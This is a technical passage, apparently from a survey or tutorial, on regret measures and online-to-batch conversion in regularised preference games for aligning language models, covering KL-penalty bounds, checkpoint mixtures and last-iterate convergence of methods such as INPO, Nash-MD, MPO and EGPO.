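The difference gets much larger if the Condorcet winner is only slightly better than the other answers. Suppose we add to the three-answer cycle a fourth answer, W, that beats each of A, B and C with probability 0.51, and the max-player cycles through A, B and C for 900 rounds. The best fixed rival is now "always W", which gains 0.01 per round, so Max-Nash regret is 9, while Max-Best-Response regret is still 270.

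How bad can it get? Let m be the Condorcet winner's smallest edge over any other answer, and M the largest edge between any two answers. A best response gains nothing when the max-player gives the Condorcet winner and at most M when it gives anything else. The fixed rival that always gives the Condorcet winner gains at least m on those same occasions. It follows that

Max-Best-Response ≤ (M/m) × Max-Nash.

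In the example with 9 and 270, M/m = 0.3/0.01 = 30, which equals the ratio of the two regrets. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also describe a relaxed form of strong stochastic transitivity, in which x's edge over z may be smaller than the other two edges by a factor of up to γ. Under this condition, the same answer-by-answer comparison of gains gives γ in place of M/m. In the example with 120 and 180, γ is 4.

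The argument for Bradley-Terry fails when λ > 0. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) gives the formula for the best response with a KL penalty: the rival gives answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(J(y, π)/λ), where J(y, π) is the probability that y beats an answer from π. The best response therefore depends on the differences between the answers' win rates as well as their order. Under Bradley-Terry, the top-scored answer has the highest win rate against every policy, but the size of its lead depends on the policy. So the best response usually changes with π even though the ranking of the answers doesn't.

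### A KL penalty limits the ratio in every game

With the penalty, the two types no longer coincide under Bradley-Terry, but they can't be arbitrarily far apart in any game, cyclic or not. If policies are unrestricted, so that they may be any distribution over answers, then

Max-Nash ≤ Max-Best-Response ≤ (1 + 1/(4λ²)) × Max-Nash.

The left-hand inequality is part of the general order. The right-hand one is derived below rather than quoted from a paper. The derivation combines an identity that Zhou and colleagues prove with the symmetry of the game and a standard inequality. It treats a single prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the general case.

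**The player's shortfall against the Nash policy.** Let π* be the Nash policy of the regularised game. It is the best response to itself, so by the formula above,

λ·ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) = J(y, π*) − a constant.

Use this to replace J(y, π*) in the definition of J_λ(π, π*). The reference model cancels, which leaves J_λ(π, π*) = a constant − λ·KL(π, π*). Setting π = π* shows that the constant is 1/2. Hence

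1/2 − J_λ(π, π*) = λ·KL(π, π*).

The shortfall against the Nash policy is thus a direct measure of how far the player is from it.

**The shortfall against any other rival.** By symmetry, the Nash policy's own shortfall against a rival σ is −λ·KL(σ, π*). Write K for KL(π, π*) and L for KL(σ, π*). Expanding the payoffs, where all the penalties cancel, gives

1/2 − J_λ(π, σ) = λK − λL − X,

where X is the sum over all pairs of answers of

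(π(y) − π*(y)) × (σ(y') − π*(y')) × (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2).

The rival loses λL by deviating from the Nash policy and can gain −X by exploiting the player's own deviation from it.

**Limiting the rival's gain.** P − 1/2 is never larger than 1/2 in size, so |X| is at most half the product of two sums, the total absolute difference between π and π* and the total absolute difference between σ and π*. Pinsker's inequality states that the total absolute difference between two distributions is at most √(2·KL). The two sums are therefore at most √(2K) and √(2L), which gives |X| ≤ √(K·L). For every rival,

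1/2 − J_λ(π, σ) ≤ λK − λL + √(K·L).

The right-hand side is largest at L = K/(4λ²), where it equals λK + K/(4λ). Since λK is the player's shortfall against π*, the player's dual gap is at most (1 + 1/(4λ²)) times that shortfall.

The dual gaps sum over the rounds to Max-Best-Response regret. The shortfalls against π* sum to at most Max-Nash regret, because π* is one of the fixed rivals that Max-Nash regret allows. This completes the proof. Applying the argument to both players gives the same factor between the two Average regrets.

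The bound also holds if the learner and its rivals choose from a limited class of policies, as long as that class contains π*. Nan and colleagues assume that their class does.

### Checking the bound on the cycle

Suppose both players again cycle through A, B and C for 900 rounds, now with λ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model. The Nash policy is uniform. "Always A" has a KL divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.099 from it, so it falls short of the Nash policy by about 0.110 per round. Any other fixed rival also breaks even on plain comparisons over a full cycle but incurs a larger penalty than the uniform policy, so the uniform policy is the best fixed rival. Max-Nash regret is about 98.9.

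In a round where the max-player answers A, the best response gives C about 95% of the time, A about 5% and B almost never. The dual gap is then

0.1·ln 3 + 0.1·ln[(e³ + 1 + e⁻³)/3] ≈ 0.305,

and Max-Best-Response regret is about 274.6. The true ratio is 2.8, while the bound allows 26.

The penalty narrows the gap between the two types of regret mainly by raising the smaller one. Without it, Max-Nash regret was zero because the cycling policies averaged out to uniform. With it, the max-player incurs a penalty of 0.1·ln 3 in every round for being deterministic, while the uniform rival incurs none.

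The bound is loose here, but the ratio between the two regrets can still grow as 1/λ². Suppose a max-player stays close to uniform, giving one answer 40% of the time and the others 30% each, and rotates the favoured answer. With λ = 0.1, its Max-Nash regret over 900 rounds is about 0.87 and its Max-Best-Response regret is about 3.55, a ratio of 4.1. As the rotation gets smaller, the ratio approaches 1 + 0.03/λ², which is about 4 for λ = 0.1 and 301 for λ = 0.01. The bound allows a ratio of 2,501 for λ = 0.01. A better argument might improve the constant, but no bound that grows more slowly than 1/λ² can hold for every game.

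Zhou and colleagues prove a related bound on the dual gap. In this notation, and halved to match the one-sided gap, it is

λ·KL(π, π*) + (|Y|²/λ)·KL(π*, π),

where |Y| is the number of possible answers. That is enough for their purpose, which is to show that the gap shrinks as their algorithm converges. It doesn't give a useful comparison between regrets. A language model has an astronomical number of possible answers, and the second KL term is infinite if π never gives an answer that π* sometimes gives. The factor |Y|² comes from bounding the preference matrix by its row sums. The derivation above uses its largest entry, which is at most 1 however many answers there are.

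The proof also works for penalties other than the KL divergence. Lee and colleagues allow any penalty that is strongly convex with strength s relative to the total absolute difference between policies. For such a penalty, both shortfall identities become inequalities in the direction the proof needs, and the same steps give a factor of 1 + 1/(4λ²s²), where s = 1 for KL.

### Regularised and plain regret

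All these comparisons are between regrets with the same λ. A small regularised regret doesn't imply a small plain one. Lee and colleagues show that

plain Max-Best-Response ≤ regularised Max-Best-Response + λ·D·T,

where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the reference model, and the last term grows in proportion to T. Take the earlier reference model (60% A, 20% B, 20% C) with λ = 0.1, where "always C" wins about 55.5% of plain comparisons against the regularised Nash policy. If both players use that policy in all 900 rounds, all four regularised regrets are zero, but both plain Max regrets are about 50 and both plain Average regrets about 100. Lee and colleagues' inequality allows up to 0.1 × ln 5 × 900 ≈ 145 for the plain Max-Best-Response regret.

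## How does online-to-batch conversion turn a regret bound into a final policy?

A regret bound covers a sequence of T policies, but a developer usually wants one policy at the end. Online-to-batch conversion takes a single policy from the run and turns the regret bound into a guarantee for that policy. The name contrasts an online learner, which processes data one item at a time, with a batch learner, which takes a whole data set and returns one rule.

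Online-to-batch conversion began outside game theory. Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, ran an online algorithm, collected the hypotheses it used and picked the one that did best in a later testing phase. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001), in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, showed that any online algorithm for classification or regression yields hypotheses whose expected loss on new data can be bounded with high probability. Testing is awkward in a preference game because a policy's dual gap depends on the best response to it, and a test set of comparisons may not contain any answers from that best response. The usual conversion for games therefore averages the policies, which needs no testing phase.

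### One learner and independent data

Let f(x, ξ) be the loss of a decision x on a data point ξ, and let F(x) be its average over the distribution that the data come from. In round t the learner picks x_t using only the earlier data points, then sees ξ_t and incurs the loss f(x_t, ξ_t). Its regret against a fixed decision u is

R_T(u) = Σ [f(x_t, ξ_t) − f(u, ξ_t)].

Suppose the data points are independent draws from the distribution, and f is convex in x, meaning that the loss at an average of decisions is at most the average of their losses. Then the average decision x̄ = (x_1 + … + x_T)/T satisfies

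E[F(x̄)] ≤ F(u) + E[R_T(u)]/T.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a short proof, which here takes three steps.

1. Since x_t depends only on earlier data, ξ_t is a fresh draw, and the expected value of f(x_t, ξ_t) equals that of F(x_t). The expected value of f(u, ξ_t) is F(u).
2. Adding up the rounds gives E[R_T(u)] = Σ E[F(x_t)] − T·F(u). The average of the E[F(x_t)] is therefore F(u) + E[R_T(u)]/T.
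3. By convexity, F(x̄) is at most the average of the F(x_t).

Step 1 relies on independence, so it fails on a second pass through the data, when x_t would depend on a point the learner has already seen. Even a single pass guarantees a low loss only on new data, and *Online Learning* notes that it can fail to minimise the average loss on the data set itself.

Only step 3 requires convexity, and outputting one of the T decisions at random avoids that requirement. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes this alternative. The expected loss of the random decision is exactly the average of the E[F(x_t)], even if f is not convex. The advantage of the averaged decision is that it also has high-probability bounds when the losses are bounded.

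Neither method guarantees anything about the last decision x_T. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) changes the procedure so that the losses of the iterates themselves approach the minimum, but that result is for a single learner with a convex loss.

### Freund and Schapire's averaging argument

In a game, a learner's loss depends on an opponent who may react to the learner, so there is no fixed function F to minimise. Freund and Schapire showed in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) that averaging still works, and developed the argument further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Their first example is rock-paper-scissors with a loss of one half for a tie, which has the same structure as the three-answer cycle.

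The learner has n options and plays a probability distribution P_t over them in round t. The opponent plays a distribution Q_t over its own options, and the learner's expected loss is M(P_t, Q_t), between 0 and 1. The learner gives each option a weight and plays it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round it multiplies the weight by β^(the option's loss), where β is between 0 and 1, so options that keep losing fade away. With β tuned to the number of rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed distribution by at most

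Δ_T = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T,

whatever the opponent does.

Now let the opponent play a best response in every round, and write P̄ and Q̄ for the two players' average distributions. Then

max over Q of M(P̄, Q)
= max over Q of (1/T) Σ M(P_t, Q)
≤ (1/T) Σ max over Q of M(P_t, Q)
= (1/T) Σ M(P_t, Q_t)
≤ min over P of (1/T) Σ M(P, Q_t) + Δ_T
= min over P of M(P, Q̄) + Δ_T.

The two equalities that introduce P̄ and Q̄ hold because M is linear in each player's distribution. The steps between them move a maximum inside a sum, use the fact that Q_t is a best response, and apply the learner's regret bound. The last line is at most the value of the game plus Δ_T, so P̄ is within Δ_T of optimal against every opponent. Because Δ_T shrinks to zero, the chain also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem, which the existence of a Nash policy depends on.

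The chain doesn't require independence, since it holds for any sequence of opponents' choices that are best responses. With three options, Δ_T falls to 0.01 after about 22,200 rounds. However, this learner finds out after each round what loss every option would have had, while a learner in the preference game gets one random bit about one pair of answers.

### The conversion for the four regrets

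Lee and colleagues prove a version of online-to-batch conversion for regularised preference games. It holds for any two sequences of policies, regardless of which algorithms the players use or whether the opponent plays best responses. Let π̄ be the mixture of the max-player's T iterates and μ̄ the mixture of the min-player's. The probability that a mixture gives an answer is the average of its iterates' probabilities for that answer. Averaging the networks' weights would produce a different policy, to which the argument doesn't apply.

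Their proposition has two parts:

- (a) max over ρ and σ of [J_λ(ρ, μ̄) − J_λ(π̄, σ)] ≤ Average-Nash/T ≤ Average-Best-Response/T
- (b) max over ρ of [J_λ(ρ, π̄) − J_λ(π̄, ρ)] ≤ 2 × Max-Nash/T ≤ 2 × Max-Best-Response/T

To prove part (a), fix the two rivals ρ and σ. The plain payoff J is linear in each policy, so J(ρ, μ̄) is exactly the average of the J(ρ, μ_t). The KL penalty is convex, so the penalty of μ̄ is at most the average penalty of the μ_t. Since J_λ adds the penalty of the policy in the second seat,

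J_λ(ρ, μ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ J_λ(ρ, μ_t).

It subtracts the penalty of the policy in the first seat, so for π̄ the inequality points the other way:

J_λ(π̄, σ) ≥ (1/T) Σ J_λ(π_t, σ).

Subtracting gives

J_λ(ρ, μ̄) − J_λ(π̄, σ) ≤ (1/T) Σ [J_λ(ρ, μ_t) − J_λ(π_t, σ)].

This holds for every ρ and σ, so we can take the maximum of both sides. The right-hand side becomes Average-Nash regret divided by T, which is at most Average-Best-Response regret divided by T.

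For part (b), use the same inequalities with the max-player's iterates in both seats and the same rival ρ each time:

J_λ(ρ, π̄) − J_λ(π̄, ρ) ≤ (1/T) Σ [J_λ(ρ, π_t) − J_λ(π_t, ρ)].

The two payoffs in each bracket sum to 1, so the bracket equals 1 − 2J_λ(π_t, ρ) = 2[1/2 − J_λ(π_t, ρ)]. The maximum of the right-hand side over ρ is therefore 2/T times the Max-Nash regret, which is at most 2/T times the Max-Best-Response regret.

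The factor of 2 might suggest that a bound on a Max regret gives a weaker guarantee, but it appears only because the left-hand side of (b) is the two-sided gap, which is twice the dual gap of π̄. Cancelling the 2 leaves

DGap(π̄) ≤ Max-Nash/T.

The left-hand side of (a) is the sum of the dual gaps of π̄ and μ̄. Neither gap is negative, so each is at most Average-Nash regret divided by T. If any of the four regrets is at most R, the max-player's mixture therefore has a dual gap of at most R/T.

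An Average bound can guarantee more if we use both players' policies. The dual gap is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions of the policy, so a mixture of all 2T policies has a dual gap of at most R/(2T). Using both players' policies gains nothing if the players are identical. For Greedy Sampling, part (b) is the useful one, because the min-player keeps exploring and part (a) guarantees little about π̄.

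### What Max-Nash regret measures exactly

In the plain game there is no penalty and J is linear, so the bound holds with equality, a fact that the comparison of Nash-type and best-response-type regrets relied on:

DGap(π̄) = Max-Nash/T.

In the same way, Average-Nash regret is T times the sum of the dual gaps of π̄ and μ̄.

A KL penalty makes the conversion slightly wasteful, and we can calculate by how much. Write ln(π_t/π_ref) as ln(π_t/π̄) + ln(π̄/π_ref) and average over the answers of π_t and then over the rounds. The result is

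(1/T) Σ KL(π_t, π_ref) = KL(π̄, π_ref) + (1/T) Σ KL(π_t, π̄).

The iterates therefore incur a larger average penalty than their mixture does, and the difference is their average KL divergence from the mixture. This difference doesn't depend on the rival, so it comes out of the maximum:

DGap(π̄) = Max-Nash/T − λ × (1/T) Σ KL(π_t, π̄).

The learner has access to its own policies, so it can estimate the last term and subtract it from its regret bound. The term is zero if all the policies are the same and stays small if they stop changing early. For another convex penalty, the term is λ times the policies' average penalty minus the mixture's penalty, with λ multiplying the whole difference.

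In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, where the max-player cycles through A, B and C, Max-Nash regret is about 0.110 per round. The correction, 0.1 × ln 3, is the same amount, so the formula correctly gives the uniform mixture a dual gap of zero.

Max-Best-Response regret in the same example is about 0.305 per round, so a bound on it would be far too pessimistic about this mixture. A guarantee for the mixture therefore doesn't require proving that best-response-type regret is small. That stronger guarantee applies to the individual iterates, which matter if a developer deploys one of them instead of the mixture.

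### How many rounds does a small gap take?

Suppose the target is a dual gap of 0.01, which in the plain game means winning at least 49% of comparisons against any rival. If an algorithm's Max-Nash regret is at most 5√T, its mixture has a gap of at most 5/√T, which reaches 0.01 at T = 250,000. If the regret is at most 50 ln T, the gap is at most 50 ln T / T, which falls to 0.01 after about 54,500 rounds. The constants 5 and 50 are illustrative.

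| Target dual gap | Rounds if regret is at most 5√T | Rounds if regret is at most 50 ln T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | about 4,170 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | about 54,500 |
| 0.001 | 25,000,000 | about 671,000 |

The logarithmic bound requires more rounds for the loosest target because its constant is larger. The two bounds cross at about 8,100 rounds, where each guarantees a gap of about 0.056. Below that gap, the advantage of logarithmic regret grows quickly. Dividing the target by 10 multiplies the required rounds by little more than 10 under the logarithmic bound, compared with 100 under the other.

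With the same bound of 5√T on Average-Nash regret, a mixture of both players' policies would reach a gap of 0.01 after 62,500 rounds, a quarter as many. In the regularised game, these numbers refer to the regularised gap, so the 49% guarantee doesn't carry over.

### Regret on the prompts and answers that occurred

Lee and colleagues' proposition involves no probability. They define J as an average over prompts and answers, so once we know the policies, both sides of the inequality are fixed numbers. Chance matters earlier, when an algorithm uses random comparisons to keep its regret small. If a regret bound fails with probability at most δ, the guarantee for the mixture also fails with probability at most δ.

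Some analyses instead bound a realised regret, which depends on the prompts that arrived and the answers the learner drew. The policy regret of Dudík and colleagues is an example. Converting such a bound takes a further step, because the learner's regret may have been low by luck.

In round t of the plain game, prompt x_t arrives and the max-player draws the answer y_t. Let s_t(σ) be the probability that y_t beats an answer from σ to that prompt. The realised regret against σ is Σ [1/2 − s_t(σ)]. Given everything that happened before round t, the expected value of s_t(σ) is J(π_t, σ), so the difference J(π_t, σ) − s_t(σ) has an expected value of zero. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale.

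The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far such a total can drift. Each difference is at most 1 in size, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

1/2 − J(π̄, σ) ≤ (realised regret against σ)/T + √(2 ln(1/δ)/T).

*Online Learning* proves the one-player counterpart, where the extra term is 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T). This term is larger than in the preference game because the learner's loss and the comparator's loss both fluctuate, so the proof needs a martingale for each. In the preference game the benchmark is the constant 1/2, so one martingale is enough. If realised regret also counts penalties on the prompts that arrived, the payoffs cover a wider range. *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022) gives the one-player bound for losses between 0 and B, with an extra term proportional to B.

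The inequality above holds for one rival chosen before the data arrive. This is enough for the one-player theorem, because its comparator depends only on the true distribution and the regret bound. In a game, the best response to π̄ depends on the data through π̄, so the inequality has to hold for every possible rival at once.

With N rivals, we can allow each a failure probability of δ/N, so the total is at most δ. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ). The table shows the effect when the realised regret is at most 5√T against every rival, the target gap is 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

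| What the bound covers | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Expected regret | 250,000 |
| Realised regret, one rival fixed in advance | about 555,000 |
| Realised regret, a million rivals | about 1,170,000 |

A large class increases the bound only modestly because N appears inside a logarithm. An infinite class needs a finite set of representatives such that every member of the class is close to one of them. Lee and colleagues use this approach when they estimate the preference function. Their model describes each answer by d numbers and the preferences by a matrix of rank at most 2r. The set of matrices is infinite, but the logarithm of the number of representatives grows in proportion to d·r, apart from a factor that depends on the required closeness.

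Some policy classes are too rich for this, such as all possible policies on an unlimited set of prompts. With a KL penalty, the Nash policy of the regularised game can instead serve as the single rival fixed in advance, because it doesn't depend on the data. The earlier comparison of Nash-type and best-response regrets showed that a policy's dual gap is at most 1 + 1/(4λ²) times its shortfall against the Nash policy. That factor is 26 for λ = 0.1, so this approach is worthwhile only when counting representatives fails or loosens the bound even more.

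### Why logarithmic regret can lose its advantage

The martingale term √(2 ln(1/δ)/T) matters most when regret is small. For a realised regret of 50 ln T against one fixed rival, a guarantee of 0.01 with δ = 0.05 takes about 157,000 rounds, compared with 54,500 if the martingale term is ignored. For large T, this term dominates and the guarantee improves only at the rate 1/√T.

van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2022), in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, discuss this problem for a single learner. In expectation, the average predictor's excess loss is at most regret divided by T. The standard high-probability proof adds a variance term that can be as large as order 1/√T. Their solution is to use algorithms whose regret bound contains a negative term that grows with the variance of the predictions, so the two cancel. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave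 statistical learning* (2016) also uses the curvature of the loss, and converts logarithmic regret over n rounds into a high-probability bound of order (ln n)/n.

Guarantees in expectation and with high probability can differ greatly. Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a regression method whose expected excess loss falls like (ln T)/T, although a version of it can have constant excess loss with constant probability, however large T is. Excess loss can be negative, so good runs offset bad ones in the average. Such offsetting is impossible for a dual gap, which is never negative. If the expected gap is 0.01, Markov's inequality guarantees that the gap is below 0.2 with probability at least 95%, which is a weak bound but needs no further assumptions.

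Lee and colleagues bound each policy's expected dual gap by the error of the estimated preference function, so they don't need to convert realised regret to expected regret. They can therefore take their regret bound for Greedy Sampling, which grows only logarithmically with T, and divide it by T without adding a term of order 1/√T.

### From a good policy back to a regret bound

The conversion also has a reverse. Suppose a procedure explores for T₀ rounds and returns a policy with a dual gap of at most ε(T₀). Explore-Then-Commit uses that policy for all the remaining rounds. In the plain game no policy has a dual gap above 1/2, so

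Max-Best-Response ≤ T₀/2 + (T − T₀) × ε(T₀).

Longer exploration increases regret at first but leaves a better policy for the remaining rounds. If ε(T₀) = c/√T₀ for some constant c, the best choice of T₀ is about (cT)^(2/3), and regret is at most about 1.5 × (cT)^(2/3). If the gap falls faster, as ε(T₀) = c/T₀, the best choice is about √(2cT), and regret is at most about √(2cT). Lee and colleagues prove regret bounds for Explore-Then-Commit with the same exponents, T^(2/3) in general and √T with regularisation. Regularisation helps because it makes the dual gap proportional to the square of the estimation error.

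Converting in this direction weakens the guarantee. With T = 1,000,000 and ε(T₀) = 1/√T₀, the best exploration phase lasts 10,000 rounds and yields a policy with a dual gap of at most 0.01. The regret bound is 5,000 + 990,000 × 0.01 = 14,900. Dividing this by T gives a guarantee of 0.0149 for the mixture of all million iterates, which is worse than the 0.01 already guaranteed for the committed policy after 10,000 rounds.

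If the learner explored for all million rounds instead, its final policy would have a gap of at most 0.001, but its regret could be as high as 500,000. The schedule with the best regret bound therefore gives a guarantee for its final policy that is ten times weaker than exploring in every round would give with the same number of comparisons.

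## When does a regret bound cover a single policy rather than a mixture?

Online-to-batch conversion gives a guarantee for a mixture policy made up of T separate models. Compressing the mixture into one model adds error, and releasing a single iterate requires a stronger bound than releasing the mixture does.

### Deploying a mixture of checkpoints

A mixture can only run if every iterate is available when a prompt arrives. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints take 16 terabytes and 250,000 take 4 petabytes. Zhou and colleagues consider a guarantee for the average policy too weak for language models because of this storage requirement, as do Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Generating an answer takes no more computation than usual, since only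 one checkpoint runs, but the server has to load that checkpoint or keep many of them in memory.

Sampling from the mixture requires drawing one checkpoint per answer and using it for every token. If one checkpoint always answers "yes" with reasons for "yes", and another always answers "no" with reasons for "no", switching between them at every token could produce a "yes" followed by reasons for "no", which the mixture never produces.

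Behaviour also becomes less consistent. Someone who asks the same question twice may get answers from checkpoints at very different stages of training, and a conversation may switch checkpoints at every turn, because each turn is a new prompt. Assigning each user one checkpoint would fix this, but a single checkpoint can be much easier to beat than the mixture.

Keeping a random sample of k checkpoints instead of the full mixture saves storage. In the plain game with N possible rivals, the sample's dual gap exceeds the full mixture's by at most √(ln(N/δ)/(2k)) with probability at least 1 − δ, by Hoeffding's inequality. For a million rivals and δ = 0.05, limiting the increase to 0.05 takes about 3,400 checkpoints.

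### Distilling the mixture into one model

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the mixture. For each prompt, the developer draws a checkpoint from the mixture, records its answer and trains the student to predict that answer. This requires no new comparisons.

The student's dual gap depends on how closely it matches the mixture. Against a given rival, each answer wins with some probability between 0 and 1. If we replace the mixture's distribution over answers with the student's, the average of these probabilities falls by at most the total variation distance between the two. This holds for every rival, so in the plain game

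DGap(student) ≤ DGap(π̄) + TV(student, π̄),

where TV is the total variation distance averaged over prompts. With a mixture gap of 0.01 and a distance of 0.03, the student wins at least 46% of comparisons against any rival.

A small distance is hard to guarantee for long answers. Training on the mixture's answers reduces KL(π̄, student), and Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, so an average of 0.0001 per token over 500 tokens adds up to 0.05, which only guarantees a distance below 0.16. The bound is often pessimistic because it counts every change of wording, even those no rater would care about.

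In the regularised game, a student that is close to the mixture in total variation doesn't necessarily inherit the mixture's regret bound, because its KL penalty can be much larger if it occasionally gives an answer the reference model almost never gives.

### Random, best and last iterates

Max-Best-Response regret is the sum of the max-player's dual gaps. If τ is a round drawn uniformly from 1 to T, then

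E[DGap(π_τ)] = (1/T) Σ DGap(π_t) = Max-Best-Response/T.

This is an equality, and it holds with or without a penalty. For a single draw, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(DGap(π_τ) ≥ a) ≤ Max-Best-Response/(a·T).

With a regret of 50 over 1,000 rounds, the expected gap is 0.05 and the chance of drawing a policy with a gap of 0.25 or more is at most 20%. The developer can draw the round τ before training starts and stop there, which saves about half the comparisons on average and requires storing only one model.

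Max-Nash regret gives no such guarantee in the plain game. If the max-player cycles through A, B and C, Max-Nash regret is zero, yet every iterate has a dual gap of 0.3. With a KL penalty, a random iterate's expected gap is at most (1 + 1/(4λ²)) × Max-Nash/T, by the earlier comparison of the two types of regret.

The best iterate's gap can't exceed the average gap, so it is always at most Max-Best-Response/T. But that iterate is hard to identify, because measuring a policy's dual gap requires finding its best response. For a language model, this takes another training run, with the probability of beating the fixed policy as the reward. Doing this for every checkpoint multiplies the compute needed for training. If the run finds only a mediocre rival, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one.

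It takes less work to compare each checkpoint with one fixed opponent. Zhou and colleagues ran each algorithm for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference model. This is a reasonable way to choose models for an experiment, but it doesn't measure the dual gap. If the reference model in the three-answer cycle always answers B, "always A" wins against it 80% of the time, while the Nash policy wins only 50% of the time. Someone using this test would therefore reject the Nash policy.

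Their results contain a mild case of the same problem. A checkpoint trained with Nash-MD beat the reference model 72.8% of the time, and one trained with Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) beat it 71.9% of the time, yet the MPO checkpoint won 53.6% of their direct comparisons. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive, but it isn't a cycle, because ranking MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference third agrees with all three results. The results do conflict with the Bradley-Terry model if the 0.9-percentage-point difference between the win rates against the reference is more than noise.

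Developers most often release the last iterate, and a regret bound alone barely limits its dual gap. Suppose the dual gap is 0.3 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero otherwise. After 1,024 rounds the Max-Best-Response regret is only 3.3, so a random iterate has an expected gap of about 0.003, but the last iterate has a gap of 0.3. Explore-Then-Commit avoids this problem because its last iterate is the policy it committed to.

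| Output | Limit on its dual gap | Gap in the A, B, C cycle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Max-Nash/T | 0 | Storing the checkpoints, or distilling them accurately |
| Random iterate | Max-Best-Response/T in expectation | 0.3 | An unlucky draw |
| Best iterate | Max-Best-Response/T | 0.3 | Identifying it |
| Last iterate | None from average regret alone | 0.3 | Needs a separate proof |

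The converse does hold. If the dual gap in every round t is at most g(t), then Max-Best-Response regret is at most the sum of the g(t). If g(t) shrinks geometrically, that sum stays bounded however long training lasts.

### Why low-regret play can keep circling

Multiplicative weights, the algorithm behind Freund and Schapire's averaging argument, can have low regret without ever settling down. In self-play on the plain game, its update is

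π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(s·J(y, π_t)),

where s is the step size and J(y, π_t) is again the win rate of answer y against π_t. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the right-hand side so the probabilities sum to 1. This is also called mirror descent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, prove that with a suitable step size the mixture's dual gap is at most 2√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting policy.

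The individual policies can behave very differently. Suppose some Nash policy π* gives every answer a positive probability. No answer beats π* more than half the time, and π* gets exactly one half against itself, so every answer must tie with it. Substituting the update into the KL divergence gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) − KL(π*, π_t) = ln[Σ π_t(y)·exp(s·J(y, π_t))] − s·J(π*, π_t),

where the sum runs over answers y. The last term is s/2. The logarithm is at least s·J(π_t, π_t), which is also s/2, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. So the policy never gets closer to π*, and if it starts with every answer possible, it moves further away in every round unless it is already a Nash policy. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that two players using this algorithm likewise drift away from such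 an equilibrium.

In the three-answer cycle with s = 1, a policy that starts near uniform circles the uniform policy about once every 37 rounds, and its KL divergence grows by about 3% per round. Policies on opposite sides of the circle largely cancel out in the average.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference model

Several methods for language models add a pull towards the reference model. When they can compute win rates exactly and policies are unrestricted, they share the form

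π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sλ) · π_ref(y)^(sλ) · exp(s·J(y, opponent)).

Setting λ = 0 and using π_t as the opponent gives multiplicative weights, one way to run SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. SPO rewards each answer by its win rate against the current policy. SPO's guarantee covers only the mixture and requires on the order of 1/ε² updates for a gap of ε.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also uses the current policy as the opponent, but with λ > 0. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove that

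KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − sλ)·KL(π*, π_t) + 8C²s²,

where π* is now the regularised Nash policy. The penalty pulls the policy in by a fixed fraction, while the last term allows for the outward push of each step. The push is proportional to s² and the pull to s, so smaller steps favour the pull. With steps that shrink like 1/t, the last iterate satisfies KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(λ²(T+1)). The constant C is the larger of 1 and λB, where B limits how far the logarithm of any answer's probability may move from its value under the reference model. As Zhou and colleagues point out, INPO's analysis assumes this limit without verifying it.

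Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, has a last-iterate guarantee of the same order, 1/(λ²T). Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, proportional to π_t(y)^(1−sλ)·π_ref(y)^(sλ). Exact sampling from this blend is infeasible for a language model, so the practical version uses an approximation. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one variant won 59.8% of comparisons with a conventionally trained RLHF model on text summarisation.

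*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that the last iterate converges to the regularised Nash policy at a geometric rate, with the distance shrinking by a constant factor per update, if the step size is small enough relative to λ. For a fixed reference model, solving MPO's minimisation gives exactly INPO's update with the step size rescaled, so the faster rate comes from the analysis and the choice of step size. The outward push also shrinks near the Nash policy, which INPO's proof doesn't use.

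The three-answer cycle shows why the step size matters. With a uniform reference model, λ = 0.1 and s = 1, the KL divergence near the Nash policy falls by about 16% per round. With λ = 0.01 and the same step size, it grows by 1% per round because the pull is too weak. Reducing s to 0.3 makes the divergence fall again, by about 0.3% per round.

### Looking one step ahead

Another remedy is to update against a forecast of the next policy. Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, first updates π_t against itself to get a trial policy. It then goes back to π_t and updates it against the trial policy. In the cycle with no penalty and s = 1, this changes the 3% growth per round to a 2.9% decline.

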